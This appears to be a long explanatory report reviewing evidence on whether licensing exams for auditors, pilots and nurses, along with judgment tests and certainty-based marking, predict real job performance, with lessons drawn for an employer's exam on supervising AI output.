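Swedish candidates need at least three years' experience in an audit firm before taking the exam, so their employers have had time to form an opinion of them. Ortín-Ángel, Sundgren and Millán (2025), in *CPA exam score and auditors' salaries*, followed 643 auditors from three years before the exam to two years after the results came out. They found no link between auditors' salaries before the results and their later exam scores, but after the results, higher scorers earned more. Auditors who had only just passed got raises about the same size as in earlier years, so the licence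 alone doesn't seem to have raised pay.

The Swedish study tested two views of licensing that economists have debated for decades. One is that licences mainly keep competitors out, which raises the incomes of people who already hold them. The other is that licences give employers and clients information they could not get otherwise. The results support the second view, since pay depended on the exam score and hardly at all on the licence.

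But the results also allow a less favorable reading of the exam. Firms watched these auditors work for three years and didn't pay the future high scorers more. Perhaps the exam measures something that junior auditors rarely need. Or perhaps the firms already knew who was good, but only had to pay them more once rivals could find out too, since the Swedish inspectorate releases results on request, with each candidate's name and employer. The salary data don't show which explanation is right.

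In *Is professional exam performance associated with career success for Big 4 auditors?*, Fredriksson, Hay and colleagues (2025) collected exam scores from the regulator's archives for 476 auditors in Finland at the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms. They matched the scores with tax records from 2003 to 2016 and with the public register of company accounts, which shows who signed each audit. Men who had scored higher earned more, were more likely to become partners, and had larger and more prestigious clients. Women scored about as well as men on average, but their scores had little relation to their pay and none to promotion or the size of their client list.

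### Why pay is a weak measure of audit quality

None of this shows that high scorers do better audits. The most obvious problem is that employers can see the scores. A firm that trusts the exam may promote high scorers and give them its best clients, and scores will then predict success that they helped to cause. Psychometricians call this criterion contamination. The medical studies largely avoid it, because a patient's survival doesn't depend on what the hospital thinks of the doctor's exam result.

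Audit firms also reward things other than good audits. Fredriksson and colleagues cite a German study in which auditors improved their chances of becoming partner by winning prestigious clients and by networking. The company being audited pays the audit firm, and its managers may dislike awkward questions. An auditor with many large, contented clients could therefore be excellent at finding errors or could be overlooking them.

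The difference between men and women is another reason to doubt that pay and promotion measure the quality of someone's audits. If they did, the Finnish results would mean that the exam picks out good auditors among men but not among women, which is hard to believe when both groups scored about the same. It seems much more likely that firms reward men and women differently for the same ability.

The Finnish team's claims became more careful between draft and publication. In a 2018 draft, *Do professional exams measure the quality of accountants?*, Fredriksson, Hay and colleagues concluded that the exams do, reasoning that only the most competent people become Big 4 partners. They also found that scores were unrelated to how long people stayed in the profession. The published version uses similar career measures but accurately calls them "career success".

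There are better measures of an auditor's work. When a company has to restate its accounts, correcting figures it has already published, the auditor who approved the wrong figures has probably missed something. Regulators also inspect audit files and sanction auditors for bad work. No published study appears to connect individual auditors' exam scores with restatements, inspection results or sanctions. Part of the reason, according to *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021), is that such measures also reflect the audited company's business, its managers' incentives and its legal risks, so they are weak evidence about any one auditor. Audits, like hospital care, are also team efforts.

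Barrios offers only mild support for using careers as a stand-in for quality. Across American states, faster promotion and longer tenure among accountants went with better audit outcomes, but that pattern could appear even if the individuals who rise fastest are not the ones doing the better audits.

Finland and Sweden would be good places to do the missing study of whether auditors' exam scores predict the quality of their audits. Authorities in both countries hold individual exam scores, and Finnish registers show which auditor signed which company's accounts. A researcher could check how often companies went bankrupt soon after their auditor had raised no concerns, and whether low-scoring auditors had signed a disproportionate share of those companies' accounts.

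### A year of extra study

The best-known research on accountants' licensing is about an education requirement rather than the exam. American states used to require CPA candidates to have 120 semester hours of college education, normally four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and by 2016 all 54 US licensing jurisdictions had done so. The accounting profession's national body said the change would improve audit quality.

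States adopted the rule in different years, so Barrios could treat it as a natural experiment. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state that has just adopted the rule with the change over the same years in states that haven't yet, so anything that affects the whole country, such as a recession, cancels out. The rule cut the number of first-time exam takers by 15%. It deterred both strong candidates, who pass all four sections at one sitting, and weak ones, who fail all four.

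To see whether the remaining accountants were better, Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 23,000 CPAs from 11 states. Those who had entered under the rule took as long as the other CPAs to be promoted, including to partner, stayed about as long with their firms, and left public accounting at similar rates. Their writing, judged from the job descriptions on their résumés, was no more complex.

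A null result like this could mean that résumés are too crude to show differences in quality. Barrios checked by comparing accountants with and without a master's degree. Those with one were promoted faster, so the data can pick up at least some differences. This result also suggests why the rule did so little. Candidates could make up the extra 30 hours with almost any courses, even ones unrelated to accounting, and a weak candidate could choose easy ones.

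Most other studies have reached similar conclusions. Ortín-Ángel and colleagues summarise the research as finding that the rule raised audit fees without improving audits. They also mention a 2024 study by Sutherland and colleagues, which found that the number of new candidates fell more among minorities. The size of the overall fall is less certain. One early study estimated it at around 60%, but Gramling and Rosman also found a decline in states that hadn't changed their rules, so the rule can't have caused all of it. Barrios's smaller estimate comes from a design that allows for this.

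In 2025, Barandi and colleagues linked audit partners' graduate education to the quality of their audits. This needn't conflict with the evidence on the 150-hour rule, because people who choose a graduate degree differ from people whose state requires extra credits. A degree can also signal ability or teach something useful even if requiring more hours of everyone achieves nothing.

None of these studies tests the exam itself. Candidates took the same kind of exam before and after the rule, and Barrios, like everyone else who uses the American data, could see only whether people had reached 70% on each section. The research supports the claim that "licensing requirements do little for quality" for only one requirement, a fifth year of college, and it isn't evidence against professional exams. It does suggest that employers should be sceptical of AI credentials that certify hours of training.

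### Failed tests and flights in bad weather

American pilots qualify in stages. A private certificate allows flying for pleasure, an instrument rating allows flight in cloud, a commercial certificate allows paid flying, and airline captains need an airline transport certificate. At most stages the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a written test, which it calls a knowledge test, and a practical test in the air with an examiner, which pilots call a checkride.

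The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has studied whether pilots' test results predict crashes. Its *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents* covers general aviation, which excludes airlines, air taxis and sightseeing tours. Investigators compared 72 accidents that happened in cloud or poor visibility between August 2003 and April 2004 with 135 flights that landed safely. Each of those flights involved the same kind of aircraft as an accident and was within 30 miles and 30 minutes of it. The investigators then retrieved the test records of the pilots in both groups.

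General Aviation News (2005) reported that pilots who had passed fewer than 70% of their tests were more common in the accident group. On written tests, 14% of the accident pilots had a pass rate that low, compared with 6% of the others. On practical tests, the figures were 28% and 16%. The odds of a low pass rate were about two and a half times as high in the accident group for written tests, and twice as high for practical tests. However, the accident group was small, so the 14% is only about ten people.

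The NTSB concluded that failures on both the written and practical tests are associated with a higher risk of a weather-related accident, but its own further analysis weakens the case. When its statisticians put nine factors into one model, including instrument rating, age at first certificate and previous accidents, the practical-test pass rate was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.173). The written-test pass rate wasn't among the nine. A study with 72 accidents has little power to separate that many factors, so the result shows that test failures overlap with other pilot characteristics, not that they are irrelevant.

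The way NTSB counted failures probably adds to that overlap. A pilot who fails the private checkride once, passes on the second attempt and takes no more tests has passed one test out of two, which is a low pass rate. Another pilot with the same early failure who then passes the instrument and commercial tests on the first attempt has passed three out of four and falls in the high group. The accident-free pilots did tend to hold higher certificates, and more of them were flying for pay. So a low pass rate may partly reflect that a pilot flies for fun, trains part-time and gets little supervision.

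The link between failed tests and crashes seems clearer in individual cases. Brooking, a flight examiner for New Zealand's aviation regulator, points out that the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed in 2009, had repeatedly failed flight tests and checks. The NTSB describes a pilot in a 2003 accident who had failed nine practical tests over 15 years. These cases are a good reason to look into repeated failure, but they were picked because there was a crash, so they leave out pilots who failed several times and then flew safely until they retired.

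### Why rare accidents hide the link

About one active pilot in 330 has an accident in an average year, by NTSB's count. Suppose that the doubled odds it found for pilots with poor flight-test records apply to all kinds of accidents, and that 16% of pilots have such records, as in the accident-free group. Then about 1 in 190 of those pilots would have an accident in a given year, compared with about 1 in 385 of the others. But a regulator who grounded everyone with a poor record would ground 16% of pilots, and about 189 out of every 190 of them would not have had an accident that year.

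Such low rates also make a link hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, on the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need to follow about 7,700 pilots in each of two groups for a year, or about 142,000 in each if the risk were only 20% higher. The NTSB avoided this problem by starting from accidents and looking back, which is efficient, but the result then depends on how well investigators choose the comparison flights.

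Exam results are even harder to check against accidents for airline pilots, because airlines have so few accidents. General aviation accounted for 1,614 accidents in 2004, or 94% of all US civil aviation accidents, leaving about 100 for airlines, air taxis and tours combined. Airline pilots also fly in pairs, so the other pilot often catches a weak pilot's mistake.

The largest American study of pilot qualifications shows how these difficulties combine. Knecht and Smith (2013) had no test scores for their report to the FAA, *Effects of Training School Type and Examiner Type*. They asked whether it mattered where private pilots had trained and who had tested them. Some pilots learn at schools whose courses the FAA has approved, but most learn from instructors who work more flexibly. The examiner may be an FAA inspector, a private examiner authorised by the FAA, or the flight school itself.

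Knecht and Smith started with 7,342 pilots involved in serious or fatal accidents between 2003 and 2007, but could use only 1,868 of them because the FAA and NTSB had no common identification number for pilots and the FAA's records of schools and examiners began in 1995. They compared these pilots with 63,951 others. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, predicted that nobody would have an accident, which was right 97% of the time but useless for identifying the pilots who would.

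Knecht and Smith switched to a method based on counts and found that the type of school made no difference. Pilots tested by FAA inspectors seemed to have fewer accidents, but only 22 of the pilots who had accidents were in that group, and Knecht and Smith advise readers to give the result little weight.

The study's first finding is also open to question. In its data, 1.7% of pilots who trained at approved schools were in the accident group, compared with 3.0% of those who trained elsewhere. The gap disappeared only after the researchers adjusted for risk using a measure they built from pilots' total flying hours, which they call a crude proxy. About three quarters of the records were missing, so the raw percentages may also be misleading. The safest conclusion is that the study could not show whether the school mattered.

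Better record-keeping would have fixed some of this, and an employer that wants to validate an AI exam can set it up with little effort. From the first day, the insurer would need to log which claims handler approved each draft, using the same identifier that appears on the exam results.

### How much a checkride measures

In 1942, researchers studied a civilian flight training programme and compared how well several ways of judging trainees predicted who would pass the official flight test. According to *Predicting flight training success*, a column by the flight instructor Machado, the best predictor was the instructor's opinion at the time of the trainee's first solo flight, typically after about eight hours of lessons. An interview and a questionnaire about the trainee's background came next.

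The examiner's marks on the official test correlated weakly with the instructors' ratings at the end of the course and with those of a separate check pilot. The report said that the data "raise doubts as to the value" of a test that took up so much of inspectors' time.

Machado's column doesn't give the correlations, so it is hard to say how low the agreement was. Low agreement might mean that either the examiner or the instructors judged poorly. One flight is a small sample of anyone's flying, the same weakness that the bedside exam for medical students had. Range restriction may also have lowered the correlations, if instructors put forward only the trainees they thought were ready.

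*Pink slip*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that 5,219 of 23,197 private pilot checkrides in 2009 ended in failure, or 22.5%. The reasons applicants fail may not match the causes of fatal accidents. An examiner writing for AOPA notes that applicants rarely fail the exercise in which they stall the aircraft on purpose, because they know it is coming, although loss of control causes most accidents.

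### Tests that nearly everyone passes

The written tests are easier to pass than the checkride, and two of them have become even easier. The percentages below come from the FAA's *2019 Airman Knowledge Tests* and *2025 Airman Knowledge Tests*.

| Written test | Passed in 2019 | Passed in 2025 | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, airplane | 90.8% | 89.6% | 81.6% |
| Commercial pilot, airplane | 96.2% | 99.2% | 91.3% |
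| Airline transport pilot, multiengine | 99.3% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| Small drones | 92.2% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

In 2025 candidates made 9,972 attempts at the airline test, and about 18 of them failed. If each attempt was by a different person and the FAA had let those 18 fly anyway, they would have had about one accident every two years, even at ten times the general aviation accident rate. The 9,954 who passed would have had about 30 a year at the ordinary rate. However dangerous the failing candidates might have been, a pass on this test doesn't show which of the other pilots are most likely to have accidents.

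Scores are only slightly more informative than whether a candidate passed. The average airline pilot candidate answers nearly 95% of the test correctly, and questions that easy do little to distinguish candidates.

A high pass rate can be reasonable. *FAA Knowledge Test Pass Rates 2025, by Exam* (2026), a page by the test-preparation company Rotate Pilot, explains that candidates for the private and commercial tests need an instructor's endorsement or a ground school certificate, and airline candidates must complete a set training programme. Anyone aged 14 or over can book the drone test, and one attempt in six fails. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on who takes the test. If instructors hold back everyone who isn't ready, the test may do little except make sure that candidates study.

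Employers run into trouble when they use a pass to rank staff. If 99% of a company's staff pass its AI course, passing gives the employer almost no information about which of them should review the assistant's work alone.

A total score can also hide a candidate's weakness in one topic. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the head of the FAA, observed that about 12 of the 60 questions on the private pilot test concern weather. A candidate could get all 12 wrong, answer everything else correctly and score 80%, when the pass mark is 70%. On the practical test, failing one area means failing the whole test. NTSB had just studied 72 accidents in bad weather, and it asked the FAA to set a minimum score for the weather questions. An AI exam that mixes questions on how to write prompts with a few drafts to judge has the same problem unless candidates must pass each part.

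### Memorised answers

Candidates can also score high because they have seen the questions before. This can cause score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in the ability the test is supposed to measure. The FAA's written tests are a good example of how this happens.

For years, companies have sold pilots collections of questions and answers that closely resemble the FAA's own. Counts (2013), in *Airmen Written Testing*, a master's thesis at Middle Tennessee State University, quotes one publisher advertising "the easiest, fastest, and least-expensive means of passing" the test. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of unfamiliar questions right and memorises a third of the collection. On a test drawn from that collection, the candidate can expect full marks on the memorised third and 60% on the rest, or about 73% overall, which is enough to pass a test they would otherwise have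 failed.

Memorising questions also narrows the gap between candidates' scores. If two candidates who would get 60% and 90% of unfamiliar questions right both memorise the same third of the exam, they can expect about 73% and 93%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, and it disappears if both memorise everything. So as more candidates memorise questions, scores rise and become less predictive.

Counts asked pilots how they had studied, and 88% agreed that they had tried to memorise questions and answers from a commercial source. The pilots also took a short test of unpublished questions written for the private, commercial and instrument levels. On average they did worse on it than on the official test.

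The difference was statistically significant with every question included, but not once Counts dropped a single ambiguous question from the instrument test. Fresh questions may also be harder, and people prepare more seriously for an official exam than for a student's thesis. The sample was small enough for one question to change the result, so the thesis supports the idea that memorising inflated scores but doesn't establish it.

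Stronger evidence comes from early 2011, when the FAA changed the questions behind at least three of its tests and unusually many candidates failed. Pilots are unlikely to have become less knowledgeable in a few weeks, so at least part of the earlier success must have depended on knowing which questions to expect. In response, AOPA and the National Association of Flight Instructors asked the FAA to bring back the old questions and delete the failures from students' records. One test-preparation company argued that the FAA should have announced the new content in advance, which is reasonable for topics but less so for the questions themselves.

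An FAA advisory committee pointed out that pilots have to memorise some things, such as particular rules and figures, and that rote learning can help people understand. A pilot who has memorised the visibility limits for a type of airspace does know them. Memorising does more harm on questions meant to test reasoning, because a candidate who recognises the question no longer has to reason. This is a serious problem for an exam of AI judgment, because once a draft with a planted error has circulated, candidates can find the error from memory instead of judging whether the draft is wrong.

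### Cheating at the audit firms

Memorising published questions is legal, but staff at some of the largest audit firms have inflated their scores more directly by sharing answers.

In June 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that KPMG would pay a $50 million penalty in a case that involved altered audit files and cheating on internal training tests. Auditors who had passed, including partners who led audits, sent their answers to colleagues. Others lowered the pass mark by changing a number in the test's web link, and some of them passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right.

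In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million, the largest penalty it had ever imposed on an audit firm. It found that 49 of the firm's auditors had sent or received answer keys to the ethics exam that many states require for a CPA licence, and that hundreds more had cheated on tests in continuing education courses. It also found that many others knew about the cheating and didn't report it, and that the firm withheld evidence from investigators. In 2024 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over answer-sharing that lasted about five years and involved senior leaders.

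These cases involve training tests and an ethics exam, not the main CPA exam, which candidates sit under supervision at test centres. The tests people cheated on were compulsory and unsupervised, and many staff seem to have regarded them as a chore, which probably explains much of the cheating. Nobody compared the results with the quality of anyone's audits, so a test that had stopped measuring anything could go on producing good scores for years.

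In Kane's terms, cheating breaks the scoring inference. The firms' regulators learned about the problem from investigations and tip-offs, because the scores looked normal. An insurer that tells all its claims handlers to pass an online AI quiz at their desks by Friday creates similar conditions. Its handlers can have the assistant they are learning to supervise take the quiz for them, without needing answers from a colleague.

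## Exams built to test professional judgment

Nursing, aviation and accounting have each tried to test judgment as well as knowledge. Nurses now work through cases that unfold question by question. Pilots rank possible decisions on paper or explain the risks of a flight to an examiner, and auditors rate their own skepticism on a questionnaire. Researchers know much more about how precise these tests are than about whether high scorers make better decisions at work.

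### A nursing case in six questions

In 2012 the committee that oversees the NCLEX asked whether the exam was measuring the right things. *Next Generation NCLEX and the New Essentials* (Schwartz and Williams, 2022) summarises what NCSBN found in earlier research, including that half of new nurses were involved in errors, that poor clinical decisions lay behind 65% of errors, and that only 20% of employers were satisfied with new nurses' decision-making. NCSBN concluded that the exam tested clinical judgment only indirectly. In 2023 it launched the Next Generation NCLEX, whose main new feature is the case study.

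Each case has six questions, one for each step in NCSBN's model of clinical judgment, which Dickison sets out in *NCSBN and the Next Generation NCLEX (NGN) Project*. Every candidate gets three scored cases along with 52 to 117 single questions. In an invented case in the same format, a 70-year-old woman had a knee replacement four hours ago and has a pump that lets her give herself morphine. Her chart shows that she is hard to wake, is breathing 7 times a minute and has an oxygen level of 86%. Her blood pressure and temperature are normal, and the dressing on her knee is dry.

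1. **Recognise cues.** The candidate marks the findings that need follow-up: the drowsiness, the slow breathing and the low oxygen.
2. **Analyse cues.** The candidate matches findings to possible causes. Too much morphine explains all three. A blood clot in the lung would explain the low oxygen, but it usually makes people breathe faster.
3. **Prioritise hypotheses.** The candidate completes a sentence naming the most urgent problem and the reason for it. Morphine is suppressing the patient's breathing, which could stop.
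4. **Generate solutions.** From a list, the candidate picks measures that would help, such as oxygen and naloxone, a drug that reverses morphine, and leaves out a sedative.
5. **Take action.** The candidate chooses what to do now: stop the pump, support the patient's breathing and call the emergency team.
6. **Evaluate outcomes.** The chart updates after a dose of naloxone. The patient is awake and breathing 14 times a minute, but her pain has gone from 2 out of 10 to 7. The candidate marks each finding as improved, unchanged or worse.

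Candidates cannot go back to an earlier question, according to *NGN Case Study Walkthrough*, a guide from the exam-preparation company Lecturio. Going back would help them a lot, since the later questions reveal much of the answer to the first.

Muntean and Betts (2026), two NCSBN researchers, describe the scoring in *Clinical Judgment Assessment*. On the old exam, a candidate who spotted two of the three worrying findings would have scored the same as one who spotted none. Now candidates get partial credit. Where they can tick as many options as they like, they gain a point for each right choice and lose one for each wrong choice, though the total can't go below zero. In the morphine case, someone who ticks all six findings gains three points, loses three and scores zero.

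This rule penalizes candidates for ticking everything only if enough of the options are wrong. If four of the six findings had needed follow-up, a candidate who ticked everything would have kept two points out of four. Another rule gives the point for a question with two linked parts, such as a problem and its cause, only if both parts are right. Candidates who name the right problem but the wrong cause don't get the point.

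### What nurses' scores show since 2023

The case format works well for measurement. Muntean's team turned each question from six cases into a standalone question and compared the two versions among nearly 55,000 candidates. The first question took 23.5% longer inside a case, because candidates had to read about the patient, but later ones took up to 44% less time. Overall, a case was 27% quicker than the same questions asked separately. At about a minute per standalone question, six questions take about six minutes separately and under four and a half as a case.

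Across 111 cases and 90,000 candidates, the researchers found a median correlation of only 0.11 between answers in the same case, after accounting for each candidate's ability. A high correlation could have meant that six answers about the same patient revealed little more than two or three would.

Betts also reports that the random error in scores has fallen by about 20% since the change. The old exam would have needed to be roughly 56% longer to be that precise. Part of the gain probably comes from length, because the minimum number of scored questions rose from 60 to 70.

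These results don't show that the new scores track judgment on the job. The closest evidence comes from NCSBN's annual survey, in which newly licensed nurses say that the cases resemble what they do every day. At NCSBN's 2026 symposium, someone asked whether anyone had compared the new exam with patient outcomes, and neither presenter knew of such a study. Muntean replied that the priority is for nurses who pass the NCLEX to practise safely, which is what an outcome study would test.

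Candidates did much better on clinical judgment than on knowledge questions at first, but the gap has since narrowed. The presenters think the narrowing is mostly regression to the mean, after schools and students prepared heavily for the launch. Registered nurses do worst at prioritising hypotheses, and Betts could not explain why.

Researchers outside NCSBN have mostly gone back to predicting who will pass. Shah, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Exit Exams and Next Generation NCLEX-RN*, followed 1,753 students who had taken a practice exam near the end of nursing school. Of those who averaged at least 850 on its scale of 300 to 1,200, 98% passed the new NCLEX on the first attempt, compared with 94.1% of the whole sample. Elsevier paid for the study and employs two of its authors. The practice exam copies the NCLEX's new question types, so the study shows that one test predicts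 a similar one.

### A hospital's own test of new nurses

In arguing for changes to the exam, Dickison cites an assessment that hospitals give to newly hired nurses. *A Crisis in Competency* (Kavanagh and Szweda, 2017) reports the results for more than 5,000 new graduates whom a large academic medical centre in the American Midwest assessed between 2010 and 2015. The nurses responded to clinical scenarios before they started work, and only 23% showed the competence the centre expected at entry level.

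Later results were worse. In Kavanagh and Sharpnack's analysis of data from 2016 to 2020, as described in an American Nurse article, 14% of new nurses met the standard. Another 29% had trouble recognising an urgent condition or a change in the patient, and 57% needed to improve in managing problems, for example in choosing what to do or explaining why.

Most of these nurses had already passed the licensing exam, so the figures suggest that it is very lax. The evidence is limited, though, because one employer chose to hire all of these nurses, and a large teaching hospital has sicker patients than most places where new nurses work. The nurses had trained at many different schools but were still not a random sample of graduates. The fall from 23% to 14% could mean that nurses are less well prepared, or it could reflect a change in whom the hospital recruited or how strictly the assessors marked.

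The larger problem is that the published results don't link the ratings to anything the nurses did later. If the 77% who fell short went on to make more errors than the rest, the hospital's assessment would have detected a weakness that the NCLEX missed. If they didn't, the standard may be too high. The American Nurse article leans toward the second explanation, calling it unrealistic to expect new graduates to be fully ready for practice. A hospital that has used the same assessment since before 2023 could at least check whether nurses who passed the new NCLEX do better on it than nurses who passed the old one.

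### What pilots would do, and what they did

A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and offers several responses. Driskill, Weissmuller and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating the Decision-Making Skills of General Aviation Pilots*, built one for the FAA with 51 scenarios. The psychologist David Hunter was among the authors. The 246 pilots who took it ranked four responses to each scenario from best to worst, and the researchers had safety experts rank the same responses. An invented example:

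> You are flying home in a small aircraft and have no instrument rating. The cloud ahead is lower than forecast. Do you (a) turn back toward the clear weather, (b) descend and continue below the cloud, (c) continue for ten minutes to see if the weather improves, or (d) land at a small airfield nearby?

Suppose the experts' order is a, d, c, b. A simple way to score an answer is to add up how many places each response is from its position in the experts' order. A pilot who answers d, a, c, b is 2 places off, and one who answers b, c, d, a is 8 places off, the worst possible result. Ranking gives some credit for a near miss, which makes sense here because good pilots could disagree about whether to turn back or land.

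Hunter (2003) compared pilots' scores on a test of this kind with the hazardous events they reported, such as running low on fuel or flying into cloud by accident. Pilots with better scores tended to report fewer of these events. Most judgment tests can't show this much, and hazardous events are easier to study than accidents, which are rare. But a pilot who doesn't notice danger will report little of it, and pilots who died could not report anything. A bad scare may also teach good judgment, which would hide some of the link between poor judgment and hazardous events.

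In *Flying Solo*, Irwin, Sedlar and Hamlet described 12 take-offs to 101 private and other general aviation pilots and asked whether they would go. The problems included a missing checklist and missing sunglasses. This format is closer to a claims handler's decision to send a letter or hold it. If some of the flights are reasonable, a go/no-go test can detect excessive caution as well as recklessness.

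### Risk management on the checkride

The FAA has also tried to test judgment in the air. In 2016 it began replacing its practical test standards with new ones that list, for each task, the risks an applicant must manage as well as the knowledge and skills required.

Flying's *Why Pilots Must Demonstrate Risk Management* (2020) describes the FAA's written tests from a ground-school teacher's point of view. The author recalls that the FAA wanted a bell-shaped spread of scores, but well-prepared students kept getting the questions right. The FAA responded with trickier questions about trivia, and classes had to cover those instead of what was killing pilots. A test can therefore separate candidates clearly by knowledge that hardly matters.

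Examiners don't always test judgment, even when the rules require it. *The Private Pilot Practical Test* (Hackworth, King and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 1,112 new private pilots who had passed the practical test on their first attempt. More than 95% said the examiner had tested them on stalls, but only 85% said the same of decision-making. Some may not have noticed, since an examiner can watch how applicants make decisions without telling them. Only about a quarter of the pilots surveyed gave usable replies, though earlier surveys in the FAA's Southwest Region had also found examiners skipping required topics or letting applicants repeat manoeuvres they had flown badly.

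Critics also think the scenarios are too convenient. According to the machine-written summary of Flying's *Ineffective Practical Test Standards*, an article about the older standards, examiners used scenarios to make the test efficient, and these did little to challenge an applicant's assessment of risk. The article attributed about 75% of fatal general aviation accidents to poor risk management. The complaint is understandable, because an examiner has only a couple of hours, one aircraft and the day's weather. A typical scenario is therefore an imaginary trip that fits in all the required manoeuvres near the home airport. An applicant who calls off the flight because of the morning's forecast has shown excellent judgment, but simply has to reschedule the test.

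The FAA's 2016 standards added more risk questions to the test, but examiners can still use only situations they can stage safely. The FAA records only whether applicants pass, so researchers have no risk-management score to compare with later accidents.

### Auditors who say they are skeptical

Regulators expect auditors to show professional skepticism, which means questioning what a client tells them and weighing the evidence critically. In 2010 the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published a scale to measure it. Auditors rate their agreement with 30 statements about themselves, in the style of "I like to check things before I accept them". The statements cover six qualities: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, search for knowledge, understanding of other people, autonomy and self-esteem.

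The questions in Hurtt's questionnaire have no right answers. Hurtt checked that it gives consistent results, but Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016) point out in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* that Hurtt did not check whether it predicts what auditors do. Other researchers have since tested that, with mixed results. Carpenter and Reimers found no link between scores and how auditors judged the risk of fraud. Popova found no link with auditors' first assessments either, though high scorers were more critical of evidence that arrived later. Quadackers and colleagues found that scores helped explain how auditors judged a client's explanations when the risk was low, but hardly did when it was high.

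Koch's team got a more favourable result from two experiments with 253 experienced German auditors. The auditors judged whether a company could stay in business, and the researchers varied the order of the good and bad news. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they heard last. Auditors who scored higher on the qualities concerned with evidence did this less when the evidence came piece by piece. This is a real effect on judgment, but it does not show that they would catch a misstatement. An unpublished 2008 study by Hurtt, Eining and Plumlee came closer to testing that. Higher-scoring auditors found more contradictions when they reviewed another person's audit file, especially when something in the setting had already made them suspicious.

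Some international audit firms nevertheless began telling staff their scores and urging low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. Participants filled in the scale, and a week later they examined two replies from a client's customers that didn't match the client's records. Their scores did not predict how skeptically they behaved. People who had received their scores took more skeptical actions, but their judgments were no more accurate. A simple prompt to be more skeptical improved accuracy without adding to the work.

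If feedback had this effect at the insurer, handlers would query more of the AI's letters without getting better at telling which were wrong. Under one common definition of skepticism, that would still be an improvement. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, note that some researchers treat skepticism as a personality trait, while others call an auditor more skeptical for thinking a misstatement more likely or demanding more evidence. Under the second definition, an auditor who doubted every set of accounts would rank as the most skeptical.

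A questionnaire that measures both skepticism and success at catching errors can't settle whether skeptical auditors catch more of them. *The Impact of Auditor Professional Skepticism Level on Fraud Detection Ability* (2025) used a questionnaire to study both skepticism and the ability to detect fraud among 169 senior auditors in Iran. People who think they are careful probably also think they are good at finding fraud. The experiments are better evidence, and they give an employer little reason to use the scale to choose who reviews AI output.

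### Do situational judgment tests predict job performance?

There is much more evidence from other occupations. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that employers use to choose staff. It shows that earlier researchers had often over-corrected for range restriction, which made many methods look better than they were. The table gives some of the revised correlations with job performance. The last column gives the chance that someone who scores in the top half on the method is also in the top half for job performance, assuming both measures follow bell curves.

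| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance of being in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.33 | 61% |
| Situational judgment test | 0.26 | 58% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Situational judgment tests predict job performance, but less well than plain tests of job knowledge do. Their correlation with performance was 0.26 whether candidates said what they should do or what they would do. The correlation varied across settings, and in about one in ten the true value would be below 0.13. These figures are averages over many kinds of job, and "performance" often means a supervisor's rating, which is a weak measure for someone whose job is to catch errors.

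Situational judgement tests do a little better in medicine. *Situational judgement test validity for selection* (Webster et al., 2020) pooled 26 studies and found an average correlation of 0.32 between test scores and outcomes related to how people deal with others at work. Where researchers checked, the tests usually improved on predictions from knowledge and ability tests alone. But results varied widely between studies, and Webster's team judged the studies to be at moderate risk of bias.

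An employer could thus reasonably use a situational judgment test alongside a knowledge test, but would get less from using it alone. A recent variant, the single-response test, is especially relevant to AI output because candidates rate one proposed response instead of choosing among several, which is much like judging a finished draft. *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (2025), a meta-analysis, calls these tests promising, but most of the studies it covers took place in laboratories where the result didn't matter to the participants.

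### Losing marks for confident errors

Ordinary exams give the same mark for a lucky guess as for solid knowledge. At University College London, the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced a scheme in which students also say how certain they are of each answer. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes its use in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. A student who chooses low, middle or high certainty gains 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and loses 0, 2 or 6 for a wrong one.

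A true-or-false question might state, "A dose of naloxone usually works for longer than a dose of morphine." This is false because naloxone usually wears off first, so nurses keep watching a patient it has just woken. A student who answers "false" with high certainty gets 3 marks, and one who answers "true" with high certainty loses 6. A student who answers "true" but admits to guessing loses nothing.

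Which level to choose depends on how likely the student is to be right. If that chance is p, the average mark is p at low certainty, 4p − 2 at middle certainty and 9p − 6 at high certainty:

| Chance of being right | Low certainty | Middle certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | **0.60** | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.80 | **2.55** |

In certainty-based marking, a student's best choice of certainty level changes at a 67% chance of being right and again at 80%. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, explains that students therefore can't expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence, a property statisticians call proper scoring. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for the teaching platform Moodle, adds that the levels are numbered because people mean different things by "sure".

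The scheme rewards students for knowing which of their answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose two students each get 80 out of 100 questions right. One chooses high certainty every time and scores 240 − 120 = 120. The other chooses high certainty for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and low certainty for the other 40, of which 23 are right. This student knows no more than the first but would know when to look something up, and scores 171 − 18 + 23 = 176.

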